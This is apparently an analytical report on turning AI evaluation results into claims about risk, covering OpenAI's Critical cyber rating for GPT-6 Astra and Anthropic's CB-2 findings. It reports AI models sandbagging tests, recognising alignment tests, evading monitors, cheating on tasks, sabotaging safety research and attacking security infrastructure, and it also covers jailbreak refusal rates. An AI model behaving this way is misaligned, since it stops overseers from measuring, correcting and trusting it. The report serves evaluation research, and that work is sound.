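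Public funding removes the evaluator's financial dependence on the company. AISI's studies in November and December 2026 show that a government institute can publish uncomfortable findings about leading developers' models. But AISI still needs companies' consent to test unreleased models, and in the United States a security agency can decide when to share some results. Public funding would work better if evaluators also had a legal right of access and a guarantee that they could publish everything except hazardous details.

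## Criteria for moving from a test result to a claim about risk

Outside checks can show that a result is genuine, but people may still conclude too much from it. The evidence a conclusion needs depends on what it claims. One clean success is enough to show that a model can do something. A success is clean if the model did the hard part itself, without remembering a published answer, exploiting a fault in the test or getting decisive help from a person. If a specialist confirms the FreeBSD exploit, for example, that shows Mythos Preview could write it, however many other attempts failed.

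Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a success rate is below 1%, and that result applies only to the set-up they used. They also need a reason to think that a better set-up would have failed too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises testers measuring a capability to give the model the tools and budget a capable user would have. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, testers should report the result as a lower bound.

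A model might also fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. The playbook describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or make it lose some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, but it showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these runs and in none of the comparison runs, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

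The claim that a model raises risk also needs evidence about who would use it to cause harm, which targets they could reach, and how much more damage they could do than with existing tools. An alarming result can therefore prove that a model has an ability while providing little evidence about risk. A company can argue that a very capable model poses little risk because few people can use it, but the company then needs evidence about access and safeguards rather than low test scores.

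### Ten questions to ask about a result

| Question | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Is the claim precise? | Taking "broke into a test network" to mean "can break into any company" |
| Have the testers reported the set-up and the failures? | Mistaking a rare or heavily assisted success for normal performance |
| Are there enough runs? | Mistaking luck for a stable success rate |
| Does the task measure the ability it is named after? | Treating textbook knowledge of microbes as the ability to make a weapon |
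| How well do people or older models do? | Presenting an ordinary ability as a new danger |
| Which real conditions are missing? | Assuming that defenders, or an attacker's accomplices, would make no difference |
| Is there a stated path to harm? | Leaving readers to imagine the worst, or nothing at all |
| Did the testers set the threshold beforehand? | Moving the line to suit the result |
| Who checked? | Treating a company's word as independent confirmation |
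| What would count against the claim? | Accepting a claim that no result could refute |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned many of these questions into *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests with 28 criteria. For example, they ask companies to name the kind of attacker they have in mind. Their sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. If a company cannot safely publish a detail, it can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report.

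STREAM also asks which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The testers state in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill. An easy test is therefore useful for ruling out a danger but poor at establishing one. A very hard test can help establish a danger, but failing it is little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

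A well-reported test can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Caban divides construct validity into whether the tasks cover the whole ability, whether scores predict performance in real use, and whether scores track related abilities but not unrelated ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for the laboratory trial, recommends that outside reviewers ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. One way to check would be to compare scores across many models. If scores on the "weapons" test rose and fell exactly with scores in ordinary biology, the test would measure little that is specific to weapons.

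Gaps in test coverage matter most for reassuring claims. Caban cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Good scores on all of those benchmarks would therefore provide no evidence about these abilities.

Testers should also explain which successes they excluded. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six when METR excluded cheating, and a reader who disagrees with that choice needs both figures.

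### How companies' reports measure up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, which they had all helped to write, to grade the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the companies a chance to object to the grades.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. There were seven criteria that no report met. None of the reports included an example question or a full account of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, and none stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions.

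Such omissions can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it had used an easier version in which the model picks a single answer. On the harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead of them on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. That comparison is imperfect, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one.

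These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has since improved. The grades cover only how well companies described their tests, so a company could get full marks under STREAM for a bad test as long as it described the test's faults.

Newer reports also have presentation problems, and selective emphasis can make a model look safer as well as more frightening. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. It also notes that in the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks, a finding that Anthropic included beneath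 a reassuring headline.

Thresholds are often vague as well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety rulebooks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A number would stop two people from agreeing that a model gives "significant" help while meaning very different amounts, though the underlying judgement would still not be easy.

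Readers often can't tell how independent a check was. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and the conditions under which the claim holds. A company claiming that its model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon might argue that the model failed a test, that the test was easier than the real task, and that the testers got the model's best performance. If a reader is 90% sure of each step and the steps are independent, she should be only about 73% sure that all three hold. With the argument written out, she can see which step most needs more evidence.

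The Frontier Model Forum lists common flaws in such arguments, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, ignoring contrary findings, relying on untested assumptions, and overestimating how hard it will be for attackers to get past safeguards. Alarming claims can have similar flaws, such as treating the lack of proof that a company's defences would work as proof that they would fail.

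Quantitative risk models estimate how much harm an AI system's capabilities would cause. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the step from benchmark scores to risk as an open problem. It cites one study that uses expert judgement to map scores to risk estimates, and another that divides cyberattacks into steps and uses panels of people, and panels of language models imitating people, to estimate how much AI would help with each step.

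A simple version for cyberattacks shows which information matters most. If attackers make N attempts a year, a fraction s would succeed with no defenders present, and defenders stop a fraction d of those, then

expected successes = N × s × (1 − d).

Suppose there are 100 attacks a year and a new model succeeds in 30% of runs on a range without defenders. If real defenders stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, three attacks succeed. An older tool that succeeded in 10% of runs on the same range would have produced one success, so the new model adds two successful attacks a year, not 30. These figures and the others in the table are illustrative.

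| Share of attacks that defenders stop | Successes with the new model | Successes with the older tool | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The defenders' success rate has the greatest effect on the estimate of added risk, which is 50 times as high if they stop half the attacks as it is if they stop 99%. The test ranges described earlier did not measure this rate because they had no security team. Uncertainty about the test score matters less but is still large. The 95% interval for three successes in ten runs was 7% to 65%, which gives between 0.7 and 6.5 successes per 100 attacks if defenders stop 90% of them. At the low end of that interval, the new model would be no better than the older tool.

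The table's figures also hold only if defenders stop the same share of attacks whichever tool the attacker uses. If the new model were better at avoiding detection, so that defenders stopped only 70% of its attacks, nine would succeed, an increase of eight. The increase would also be eight if defenders still stopped 90% but the number of attacks tripled because the model attracted new attackers. A test range that records only whether the attack succeeded would not measure either effect.

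Defenders may have the new model too. If it helped them stop 97% of attacks, there would be 0.9 successes a year, slightly fewer than before the model existed. Landolt and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a game-theoretic model, in which the defender's losses depend on the gap between the two sides' abilities rather than on how capable the AI is overall. Giving defenders early access to the AI opens a gap in their favour that releasing it to everyone at once would not. But the numbers in the game-theoretic model came from a panel of language models, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

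A count of successful attacks leaves out how bad each one is. Two extra attacks a year might mean two defaced websites or two hospitals without computers, so a claim about risk should describe the harm as well as the number of attacks.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

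OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, the public test of known Chrome flaws, and it scored 100%. That score is weak evidence because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that version, Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Astra is unlikely to have learned those two in training, and the software's maintainers can check them.

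In expert-led tests, Astra also attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. This is more demanding than Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits, because Anthropic had left the sandbox out of that test. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

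This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected systems, but weaker evidence that it meets the full threshold. The threshold requires "many" systems, and the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. The announcement also does not specify how much the experts helped or how many attempts failed. The failures matter little for showing that Astra can do this at all, but the experts' help matters a great deal because the threshold excludes human intervention. OpenAI had at least published the threshold before testing Astra, though it gave no number for "many".

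The December Zero Energy results support the other condition, since Astra took over a simulated company in all 11 completed runs when given only an objective. But the router fault and missing protections make it debatable whether that network counted as a hardened target.

Astra's rating describes what it can do with the right tools and access. The published results reflect the access given to approved defenders, not ordinary customers. To show how much Astra raises risk, OpenAI would also need evidence about who can obtain that access and how well its safeguards work.

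OpenAI says in the same announcement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. A high refusal rate therefore cannot support the claim by itself. This calculation does not estimate how often attackers would succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other filters and can ban users.

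OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests. In AISI's later scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a third party in 32% of runs. The tests differed in many ways, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that a rate of zero in one setting is weak evidence about behaviour in another. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar warning about its alignment tests to Astra's system card.

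### Anthropic's finding on novel weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with new ones (CB-2). The company treats its recent models as having CB-1 abilities but has judged that they do not reach CB-2. A model below CB-2 may therefore still be dangerous, and a headline that mentioned only the CB-2 result would be misleading.

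Anthropic's definition of CB-2 has changed, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. The definition used to focus on helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a leading specialist sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts.

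The change matters because a later model, Mythos 5, might have come close to the old threshold while remaining below the new one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers Mythos 5, describes the CB-2 decision as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic can reasonably improve a definition, but judging each new model against both versions for a while would help readers.

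*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the determination, based on public evidence, that the model probably does not reach CB-2. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. The review estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed chemical weapons.

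A panel of three experts could easily miss a danger. Suppose the model would give decisive help to one expert in five, perhaps because it is strong in that person's field. A panel of three would miss this 51% of the time, and a panel of ten would miss it 11% of the time. Adding experts from different fields would strengthen this finding more than having the same three run more tests.

According to the review, elicitation may also have been weak in one automated test, which involves designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The review estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At its own prices of $50 for the tokens and $150–250 an hour for a scientist, the gap would be 6 to 15 times, excluding the processor. Either way, the model might have done better with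 a larger budget, and Anthropic could check this cheaply by running the test again.

Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it let outsiders examine a near-final version for other dangers, such as misbehaviour by the model. The review calls this omission highly concerning.

The same uncertainty extends to other models. Anthropic also put Opus 5 below CB-2, and assessed that its chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of Mythos 5. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, this comparison would not reveal the error.

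The public evidence makes it likely that these models cannot replace leading weapons specialists, but this is much less certain than Astra's ability to exploit unknown flaws. OpenAI could point to a few working exploits, whereas Anthropic had to show that no expert with enough time and money could have got more out of the model. The difference in certainty therefore does not mean that Anthropic's testers were less careful than OpenAI's.

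### How much proof to act, and how much to assert

Some critics want much stronger evidence before anyone raises an alarm. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, who dismissed evaluations as a flawed method designed to attract headlines. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argued that most papers on scheming lack basic rigour and rely on cherry-picked results, and the Cambridge researcher José Orallo described AI evaluation as "in disarray". These objections are strongest against tests of what models tend to do, such as the blackmail study, and have little force against an exploit that a maintainer can reproduce.

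Critics also want companies to justify their claims that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025, argues that companies usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety, even though the models often score well on tests of dangerous capabilities. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives o3 as an example. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping beginners make known biological threats, although o3 matched or beat experts on most of the tests. OpenAI did not say what results would have changed this conclusion.

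Those who favour precaution argue that waiting for proof could be disastrous when the potential harm is severe. Anthropic acted on this principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons.

Much of this dispute disappears once one separates the evidence needed to take a precaution from the evidence needed to claim that a model is dangerous. As with the warnings to banks, a cheap precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a company's safeguards are worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, and the evidence puts it at 20%. The company should add the safeguards, but it should not announce that the model is dangerous, because statements made on such evidence would be wrong four times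 out of five and people would learn to ignore even the correct ones.

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before concluding that the model had reached its Critical threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It did not say that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, after further tests. A newspaper that reported the August announcement as a finding that Astra was critically dangerous would have overstated it.

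Precaution has drawbacks that its supporters can overlook. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems. If that delays repairs, the harms of the safeguards include the attacks that the repairs would have prevented. The strength of evidence needed also depends on whether a decision can be undone. A company can relax its safeguards later, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so weaker evidence can justify delaying an open-weight release.

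The standard of evidence should also be higher when other people bear the consequences of acting on a claim. According to Simula, an emergency US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. Customers and competitors have good reason to demand more evidence for an order like that than for a company's decision to add safeguards to its own product.

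The argument for precaution is also open to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough loss. "We cannot rule it out" is a particularly weak basis for precaution, since a company that tests badly can rule out very little. The statement is more useful if the company says which test result would rule the danger out, runs that test, and relaxes the safeguards if the model passes.
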